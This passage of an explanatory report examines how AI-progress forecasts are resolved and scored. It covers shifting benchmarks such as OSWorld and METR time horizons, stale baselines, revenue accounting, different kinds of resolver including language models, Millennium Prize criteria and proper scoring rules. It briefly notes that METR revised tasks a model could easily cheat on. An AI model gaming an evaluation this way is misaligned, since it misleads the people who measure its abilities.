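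Another claim was that AIs can do everything taught by a computer science degree. When a trader asked why this wasn't already true, the creator changed the test to whether there is an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. That is a much stronger claim, since a job involves many things that no degree teaches. The question could therefore resolve "no" even if the scenario is right about the degree, and its headline still uses the original wording.

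The creator left out the claims that outsiders would struggle to check. Private companies' spending and electricity use were too hard to assess, and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether a secret model was speeding up its research. The omission is understandable, but it means none of the five questions tests whether AI is speeding up AI research, which drives the whole scenario.

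## When the measurement changes before the deadline

Even a carefully worded question depends on a benchmark, a company's reporting or a poll, and any of these can change between the forecast and the deadline. At least seven of the eleven questions in the AI 2025 survey had a measurement problem. A few changed an answer, and others only made it harder to interpret. A sentence or two in the resolution criteria would have settled most of them.

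### The test is edited

OSWorld, the survey's benchmark of everyday computer tasks, keeps changing. A major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, according to a summary by Greg Burnham that Epoch AI quotes. The maintainers have since rewritten 10% of the instructions, and 10% of the tasks use live data from the web. The survey's respondents had therefore forecast scores on a version of the test that hardly anyone was running by the end of the year.

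Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, and adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not convert one into the other. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a trader compared two systems that had been tested on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26–28% on the original to about 36% on the new version, OSWorld-Verified, while the score of OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31%.

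Eli Lifland, who was in charge of the survey's answers, at first told traders that scores on the new version should not automatically count. Lifland planned to ask the OSWorld team for a score on the original version and, if that failed, to estimate one or void the question. In the end, the survey used the new version. Epoch AI published the answer as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. A trader had noticed that the leaderboard showed only one type of system by default, which may explain why the higher score was overlooked.

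The correction doubled the median forecast's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also raised AI's score just above the 72.4% scored by computer science students, but the students were tested on the original tasks.

The usual remedy is version pinning, or naming the exact edition of the test that counts. The survey did this for Cybench by specifying the tasks published in August 2024. Pinning fails if everyone stops running the old edition, so the criteria also need a fallback. For OSWorld it might read: "If nobody publishes a score on the original tasks after 1 October, use the new edition, provided that no system's scores on the two editions differ by more than five points. Otherwise the question is void." On the trader's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores differed by more than that, which alone would have voided the question.

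### Evaluators get different scores

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, which the survey's organisers adjusted to 24% after their cost estimates. The highest score in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was 18.7%. The survey gave late respondents OpenAI's result as the starting level but took the final score, 40.7%, from Epoch AI. Progress over the year was 16.7 points by the survey's figures, or 22 points if both the starting and final scores come from Epoch AI.

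The change in measurement may have affected the forecasts too. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before o3's announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. It attributes the overshoot to people reading too much into o3, but some of it could equally have come from forecasters starting from a figure that the final evaluator would have measured as lower.

OpenAI also had unusual access to FrontierMath. Binksmith and colleagues disclosed that it had commissioned the benchmark and held the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI kept back. The survey's rules allowed the resolver to adjust or disqualify a score given evidence that a model had trained on the test, but they did not explain how to calculate an adjustment.

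Even a single evaluator can get different results by changing its software. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from Vivaria, a system it had built, to Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks under both. The 50% time horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this is noise, since only o3 and GPT-4o showed statistically significant differences in success rate. Both did better under the old software.

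A question should use the same named evaluator for the starting level and the answer, and should rank fallback evaluators in case that one publishes nothing. Taking the highest score from any source is simpler, but it favors the evaluator with the most generous test conditions.

### Missing and unpublished results

The RE-Bench question strictly had no answer, because the evaluation used to resolve it covered only five of the seven tasks. The organisers used the five-task score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 1.13, which was very close to the median forecast of 1.1.

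The two missing tasks could have mattered a lot because the tasks' maximum scores vary widely. According to the survey materials, the highest achievable score is 1.25 on one task and 2.53 on another, with an average of 1.82 across all seven. Depending on which two tasks are missing, the average maximum for the other five could be from 1.54 to 2.03. Also, nobody had run the test on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which Epoch AI thinks might have beaten Gemini. The forecast that looks almost perfect may therefore have been too low.

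METR's time horizons have similar gaps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, warns against treating them as a complete record of the most capable models. Each evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some releases. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement. The highest reported horizon can therefore be well below the highest any public model would achieve.

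Sometimes the developer has a result and keeps it private, or publishes a different one. In spring 2025, o3 still had no public Cybench score. OpenAI had instead tested it on the company's own set of hacking problems, where o3 scored 58% and Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long web investigations, scored 70%. Nobody outside the company could convert those into Cybench scores. Anthropic disclosed more than many respondents had expected, and its Cybench result set the final answer at 82%, 20 points above the median forecast.

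Secrecy is a bigger problem for questions about computing power. When AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026, it guessed that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. It said its uncertainty was extremely wide because companies disclose so little. A resolver who needs a number for such a question has to rely on someone's estimate.

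The criteria can handle missing results by setting a minimum coverage, such as six of the seven tasks, and naming a fallback source. They should also specify what happens if the company publishes no score. A question on whether the company will report a score above 80% then resolves as no. Using one question for whether the company will publish a score by the deadline, and another for what the score will be if it does, would separate the model's ability from the company's publicity policy. The second question is void if the company publishes nothing.

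### The category disappears

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four risk categories the survey used with three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two of the survey's questions already had answers by then, because Deep Research had reached "medium" for cybersecurity and o3-mini had reached it for autonomy.

The other two questions were about persuasion and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that both would be ambiguous, because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion and had changed how it tracked CBRN risk. But in the final results only the persuasion question was void. The organisers counted the CBRN question as a yes, after OpenAI had given later models a "high" rating in the new biological and chemical category.

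That decision is defensible, because the original definition of "high" included giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met it. Still, the organisers had said in May that the question was unanswerable, and the median respondent had put the chance of a yes at only 30%. Whether the question counted visibly changed how well the group appeared to have forecast risk.

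A succession rule such as this one would have removed the doubt: "If OpenAI replaces this category, use the new category that covers the same harm, and the rating whose published definition is closest to the old 'high'. If there is no such category at the deadline, the question is void unless it has already resolved yes."

The final clause is fair to people whose yes forecasts have already come true, but it introduces a slight bias. A question of the form "by the end of the year" can resolve yes in February but cannot resolve no until December. If a publisher drops several categories in April, the questions that have already resolved yes still count, while those heading for a no become void. A reviewer should therefore list each void question with its status on the day the publisher dropped its category.

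### The starting figure is out of date

Forecasters usually start with the current level and multiply it. The survey's outdated revenue baseline of $4.7 billion was the sum of $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2024, and $0.1 billion for xAI in November. By December, OpenAI alone had reached about $5.5 billion.

The error was large, but it accounts for less than a third of the eventual miss. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, while tripling Epoch AI's corrected total of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. The answer was $30.4 billion, so even the corrected forecast would have fallen more than $11 billion short. Reviewers also need to be careful about which starting figure they use to calculate growth, because revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025 from the corrected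 total but about 6.5-fold from the figure in the survey.

Starting figures can also go out of date while a survey is open. On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, and gave 1.5 hours as the current record. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours. Anyone who answered in April thought they were forecasting more than a doubling, but most of that increase had already happened or was about to be announced.

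A stale figure doesn't change the answer to the question, so it needs a different remedy from the other problems. Organisers should print the date of each component beside the starting level, keep the survey open for days rather than weeks, and record when each person answered. If a new figure comes out while the survey is open, they can show it to everyone and invite revisions. The 2025 survey's organisers updated their reference figures after o3, but only several weeks after the survey opened. Epoch AI found that some respondents were still reasoning from a SWE-bench Verified score of 55% rather than 72%.

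### The accounts follow different rules

In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. The following month Axios reported that it was about $20 billion lower (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Sources said that the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $20, the developer can report either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or $80 of revenue. Either can be reasonable, depending on the contract. But a total for several companies may combine figures that follow different rules, and a company can appear to grow by switching from one rule to the other. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the three companies at the end of 2026 was $110 billion, so a $20 billion difference in one company's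 accounts would be nearly a fifth of the forecast.

The choice of month matters too. The survey's wording, "publicly reported … by December 31st", allowed the annualised figure to be based on October's revenue instead of December's if that was the latest reported. For companies whose revenue grows 4.8-fold in a year at a steady rate, the October figure would be about 23% lower than the December one.

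A better version of the question would ask for December's revenue times twelve, accept reports published up to the end of February, and count partner sales the same way for every company. If a company reports only figures that count partner sales differently, the resolver needs a named source for the conversion or a rule to use the midpoint of published estimates.

The survey's poll question had a smaller gap of the same sort because it did not say which months of Gallup's polling to average. The starting share of Americans naming technology as the top problem was 0.38% averaged over September to December 2024, and 0.45% if the average started in March. The answer for 2025, about 0.625%, also depends on the period. The choice of months made no difference here because the median forecast was 2%, but a closer forecast could have been too high under one average and too low under another.

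### The scale runs out

Some benchmarks have a practical limit below their maximum score. On SWE-bench Verified, separate analyses suggest that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, so a perfect programmer might score only 90 to 95%. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them. The survey's median forecast for the best single system was 88%. On RE-Bench, some respondents apparently didn't notice the estimated maximum of 1.82 and forecast scores above it.

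A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. FrontierMath saturated quickly. Its best score was 2% when the survey opened and 40.7% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A question about next year's best score on those problems would now do little to separate forecasters. Epoch AI has added a harder tier of problems and, according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, built its Capabilities Index because single benchmarks were saturating. Both leave more room for scores to rise, but they don't measure the quantity that people forecast in 2024.

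METR's time horizon has no maximum score and could in principle keep rising from hours to months. In practice, the length of METR's tasks limits it, because METR can find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it has long tasks that the model often fails.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It also removed 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. The same models then received different horizons:

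| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of these changes are within METR's wide margins of error. But older models generally moved down and newer ones up, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth over a year from 4.6 times to 6.9 times. This difference came mostly from changing the tasks. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better, but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

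The improvement did not last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger collection as "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60. So few failures remained that small choices had large effects on the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, would cut the model's horizon by 40%. The human times were also uncertain, since METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

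In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, so it could no longer be checked with the existing tasks. Harder tasks were difficult to make. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR employee described a task set, developed with Epoch AI, that models had partly saturated before it was finished.

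METR released a new version of its time horizon measurement on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

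So METR can again estimate a time horizon for the strongest public models, at least on tasks whose results are easy to check. If the work week means a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours, it is close to Cotra's 80th percentile. Models do much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecast about "how long a task AI can do" could now look too cautious or too bold, depending on which kind of task the reviewer has in mind.

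The 2026 survey's question on doubling time, as copied on Manifold, switches to a new METR task collection if it is a "clear successor" and its tasks are comparably difficult at the same length. The second condition is awkward to apply because METR had found earlier that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, so an open-ended ten-hour task may be harder for a model than a tidy one. Lifland, who has the final say, will have to decide whether the November version qualifies.

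Asking about the trend instead of the level helps with some of these problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide them by 2.3. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

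METR's January revision also changed the trend, shortening the doubling time by about a fifth, because it affected old and new models differently. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress will look faster than it is when a generation of models crosses the easier range.

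For a question about the level, the best protection is an answer that remains usable when the horizon is too long to measure reliably. The criteria could say, "If METR considers the highest measurement unreliable, the answer is 'above the longest horizon it considers reliable'." With a limit of 16 hours, that answer would still show that a forecast of 3 hours was too low, but not whether 24 or 40 hours was the better forecast, so the reviewer would have to leave those two unranked.

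## Who decides the answer, and how strictly

Even when a benchmark or dataset stays the same until the deadline, someone has to compare what happened with the resolution criteria. How strictly they do this can change a forecaster's record considerably. Six kinds of resolver are common:

| Resolver | How they decide | Where this goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecaster | Compares the old forecast with events | Benefits from a generous reading |
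| A platform's staff | Look up the source and apply the written criteria | Have little time per question and may lack expertise |
| An expert council | Judges things that no dataset records | Is slow, and the answer may depend on who sits on it |
| A panel vote | Takes the majority view, or the share of votes, as the answer | Makes people forecast opinions, and the members change |
| A named individual | States a view | May use a private definition, or never comment |
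| A language model | Searches the web and applies the criteria | Trusts weak sources and misses events that got no coverage |

### Grading one's own forecasts

By the count in the State of AI Report (2026), its authors have graded 69 of their own predictions so far:

| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit for partials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
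| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

A "partial" is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. The event may have been larger or smaller than predicted, or the trend may have come from a different company. Half credit is reasonable for a near miss on a number. For example, a 2019 prediction said a Google breakthrough would lead to at least five new startups in quantum machine learning, and the count was about four.

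Half of the 2025 predictions were graded partial, and for some of these, half credit is harder to defend. One was that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026. The authors graded it partial before the November elections, though they could have left it open. Another was that Donald Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against such laws, but the authors found no matching Supreme Court decision. The prediction earned half credit even though the less likely half had not happened.

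The authors acknowledge that readers should be suspicious of partials. Their main defence is that they publish a reason for every verdict, so anyone can dispute it. The full list, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), does make this possible, and some of the verdicts are lenient:

- A 2021 prediction said that small models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters. The record was 90.88%, by a model with 2.44 billion parameters. The authors counted a hit for a model that scored 89.53% with 475 million, which is about a fifth as many. It failed both conditions.
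- Another 2021 prediction said that AI agents using a particular design would surpass human performance in complex games. It became a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction".
- The authors gave a partial to a 2023 prediction about an election investigation with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time". Other predictions with the comment "Not yet" were misses.
- A 2023 prediction about a large AI company acquiring a chip company was a hit after the 2024 edition broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds". The grading rules say that the original wording never changes.

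Counting all four as misses would lower the record modestly, from 48% to 43% on hits alone and from 57% to 52% with half credit. The authors graded other predictions strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019 and did not upgrade it when chips became central to US export controls a few years later. Publishing reasons hasn't prevented lenient grading, but it lets a sceptical reader calculate how much the leniency changes the score.

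The other defence is that most of the predictions are about unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. If each event had had a 10% chance, being right about half of them would be extraordinary. But the authors give no probabilities, so the hit rate could also mean that the events were more likely than they think. A few of the predictions were that little would change, for example that self-driving cars would remain mostly experimental and that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments. Leaving out the four clearest cases lowers the hit rate only to 46%, so easy predictions of this kind don't explain the record, though whether the rest were bold is a matter of opinion.

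Self-graders can also work out what a prediction means after making it. In 2025 the authors predicted that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end". A later State of AI Report essay sets out what that would involve, including choosing a worthwhile hypothesis and producing something that other scientists take seriously. The authors graded the prediction as partial because people did not broadly agree on how important the discoveries were. One of their nine open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027", and they will have to decide next year what it meant.

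### Staff and expert councils

Organisations that run forecasting surveys usually let their staff decide the answers to simple questions and call in experts for difficult ones. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey of several hundred AI specialists run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for deciding each answer. To find the share of US ride-hailing trips made by self-driving cars, for instance, the staff look for credible reports, such as the companies' financial filings. If there are none, they decide with advice from at least three experts outside the panel.

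A question on drug sales needs more judgement, because somebody has to decide which drugs AI discovered. Staff check whether the company describes a significant use of AI in finding the drug. If they can't confidently settle the answer, they consult at least five outside experts, whose majority view decides whether the drug counts. This saves the experts' time, but staff who are confident and wrong won't consult them.

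A council can also judge what a lab could have built if it had tried, as in the question about the high-school mathematics exam. Two equally qualified councils might disagree about that, so the criteria should specify how many members the council has, who appoints them and what majority a decision needs.

### Votes and named individuals

Some questions have no source to consult. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the definition of AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree and, if it does, a median date of 2050.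 Together these imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%).

The vote means nobody has to test an AI system in every office job. But forecasters have to predict the panel's vote as well as the technology. An expert who is certain that such a system will exist by 2050 might still doubt that most panelists will admit it.

The panel will also change long before 2100. The institute told respondents to its first survey that 40% of the panel were computer scientists and 10% were economists. By the second survey, the figures were 30% and 20%. Voters may not have the same definition of AGI in mind, since a footnote to the institute's announcement describes it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, not the 90th percentile.

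The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left the same decision to one person, asking whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. One man's statement is easier to establish than a vote, and Bostrom has thought about the subject for decades. However, he could have an unusual idea of what AGI is, or never comment. He was born in 1973, so he may not be alive to answer for the more distant dates. Naming a successor would help only with that last problem.

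Asking people to predict a vote can also confuse them, as happened with a LEAP question about the speed of AI progress. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and an AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Respondents then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues initially reported this as a 23% *chance* that the world would most closely match that scenario.

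Critics objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. Someone can expect a politician to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. Suppose a LEAP respondent thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20% = 37.5%

So she should answer 37.5% if the score penalises squared errors, although her probability is only 25%. If it penalises absolute errors, she should answer 20%, the more likely of the two results. No one could work out what she believes about AI from her answer alone.

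The institute accepted the objection. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The answers are harder to correct, because at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too.

The institute had good reason to ask about the vote, because it will be able to count the votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. It could also have asked for each respondent's own probability and left that unscored. LEAP already has an unscored question, on whether AI's impact will be more like that of credit cards, electricity or agriculture. LEAP calls this question "inherently subjective" and instead offers $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

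### Language models

A language model can resolve far more questions than any council. In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues used language models to answer 1,499 questions that their software had written the previous autumn. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. The researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous and verifiable, and that the models resolved about 95% correctly.

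The accuracy figure comes from 100 of the questions, which an expert carefully resolved by hand. The models had got four of them wrong. They resolved one yes question as no and one no question as yes, and they answered two questions that should have been void. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%.

On its own, Gemini would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions, because it tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. It also had trouble with events that get little press coverage. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list by the end of 2025. The answer was in a searchable database, but the Gemini agents did not check it properly and got the question wrong because they treated a lack of news reports as evidence that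 nothing had happened. Newer models may well do better, but none of the study's twelve topics was AI, so the study's error rate may not apply to questions about AI benchmarks and company revenues.

With a 5% error rate, a resolver will get an average of one answer wrong on a scorecard of 20 questions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Each error moves a forecaster's hit rate by five percentage points. An error can also reverse a ranking. If one forecaster is credited with 12 correct predictions and another with 11, correcting an error on a question where they disagreed could put the second ahead by 12 to 11.

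A person can check all the questions in a set of 20. At the expert's pace of 13 minutes per question, this takes less than four and a half hours. Checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours, so for a set of that size it makes sense to start with the questions on which the models disagree.

Using several models doesn't help if the criteria are wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists famous predictions and marks a verdict as "verified blind" when two language models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, agree on it. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site grades this prediction as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That is a fair test of his advice about training, but it doesn't settle whether software was better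 than radiologists at reading scans by 2021. Two models that apply the same headcount rule will naturally agree.

### Whose code?

A forecast's literal wording sometimes leads to one answer and its apparent intent to another. A reasonable rule is to follow the wording when it is clear, even if the result seems unfair, and to consider the intent only when the wording is ambiguous. Evidence about the intent should date from before the outcome, because afterwards the forecaster knows which interpretation is convenient.

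Dario Amodei's March 2025 statement that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months is hard to score because he did not say whose code. The natural reading is that he meant code in general. On this reading the forecast failed, and AI Forecast Ledger lists it as missed.

Redwood Research's narrower reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic's code, has some merit because he knew far more about his own company's programmers than about everyone else's. But he didn't call the prediction true within Anthropic until after the six months had passed. Even this reading doesn't give a clear answer, because the result depends on which code counts.

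The share of lines is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's work AI would take over, which is presumably what most listeners cared about. A model can write nearly all the lines while a person spends the day deciding what to build and fixing mistakes. A fair record would mark the forecast "missed" for all code and "undecided" for Anthropic's code, since the company had not published a count.

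### What counts as solving a Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous math problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved before 2026. In 2025 LEAP asked experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the other six by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 and about 20% by 2030.

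AI has since helped solve two of them. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Both proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

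The criteria for the LEAP question require "credible reports" from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. Without such reports, the answer is no, even though anyone reading the headline would say yes.

Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, found this rule while making his own forecasts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a yes by the end of 2027 would require a solution from before the end of 2025. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

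On Mayland's reading, the 2026 proofs came too late for the 2027 deadline and could also miss the 2030 one. One of them would meet the 2030 deadline only if an approved outlet published it by the end of 2028 and the institute then acted quickly. For the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement.

The criteria also allow a more generous reading, because they require only a report that a solution "has been found" and do not mention the prize. The institute could publish such a report on its website long before it considers an award. The question's background text says that Grigori Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, years before the institute recognised the solution. If AI solutions are dated the same way, the relevant year for both proofs is 2026, and a later report from the institute would confirm a yes for all three deadlines.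 The criteria don't specify whether the report has to appear before the deadline.

OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize, which The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes as a sign of doubt about whether the proof meets the formal criteria. The LEAP question doesn't require anyone to claim the money, but the two-year wait doesn't begin until the proof appears in an approved outlet. The Next Web also notes that OpenAI's fluid has an outside force acting on it. OpenAI says its result establishes statement C of the official problem, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules give it "sole discretion" to decide whether a solution answers the official description. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster have since proved, again with a lot of help from AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced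 Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

The other issue is how much people helped. About 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's proof, but TechSpot reports that OpenAI researchers passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as the work of both mathematicians and AI models. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he says "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

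LEAP's wording allows for this. A panel of five specialists decides whether the AI's part was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The last condition has no time limit, so panelists could interpret it differently. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been making progress on the Navier–Stokes problem for several years. One panelist might believe that people would have solved it by 2035 and vote no, while another might ask only whether they could have solved it in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis should be an easier case because it had been open since 1859.

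Two Metaculus questions use different wording. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance.

| Wording | Recognition required | Human help allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "solve or substantially assist in solving" (LEAP) | A credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute | Any amount, if five specialists find that the AI's part was essential |
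| "operating independently" (Metaculus, 2024) | A peer-reviewed journal | Apparently none |
| "solved by AI" (isinlor, 2020) | Not stated in the headline | Not stated in the headline |

The 2026 proofs could therefore produce a yes on LEAP and a no on the stricter Metaculus question, even though nobody disputes the mathematics. Mayland's 2% for 2027 may also turn out to be an excellent forecast because of the prize's waiting period, not because the problems were too hard for AI. To test whether forecasters predicted the mathematics, a survey would need a question that resolves when a complete, Lean-verified proof becomes public. A separate question could ask when the Clay Mathematics Institute will recognise it.

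## Scoring probabilities, ranges and single numbers

Once the resolver has settled the answers, the reviewer can score each forecast. Most of the scores below are penalties, so lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot do better, on average, than by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if they do worse, on average, by stating anything else.

### Why counting hits is not enough

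The simplest method counts a hit whenever the outcome is the one the forecaster thought more likely. It scores 51% and 99% the same, so someone who believes 70% can say 99% without lowering their score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score but other forecasts can get the same one.

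Counting hits works even worse for ranges. If a credible interval earns a point whenever it contains the true value, a forecaster of AI revenue scores best by answering "between zero and a trillion dollars", whatever they believe, so the rule isn't proper in any sense.

Another possible rule awards the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so an 80% forecast earns 0.8 points if the answer is "yes". This rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast, 17%, earns 0.72 points on average, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

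Gneiting and Raftery show how much damage this can do with 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each came from five runs of a weather model, and the real errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread between the runs suggested. A sensible forecaster would therefore widen the spread. Under four proper scores, the forecasts did best when the spread was multiplied by between 1.6 and 2.4, depending on the score. Under a version of the rule that uses the stated probability as the score, they did best when the spread was shrunk to a twentieth of its size, which would have made them far too confident.

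### The Brier and logarithmic scores

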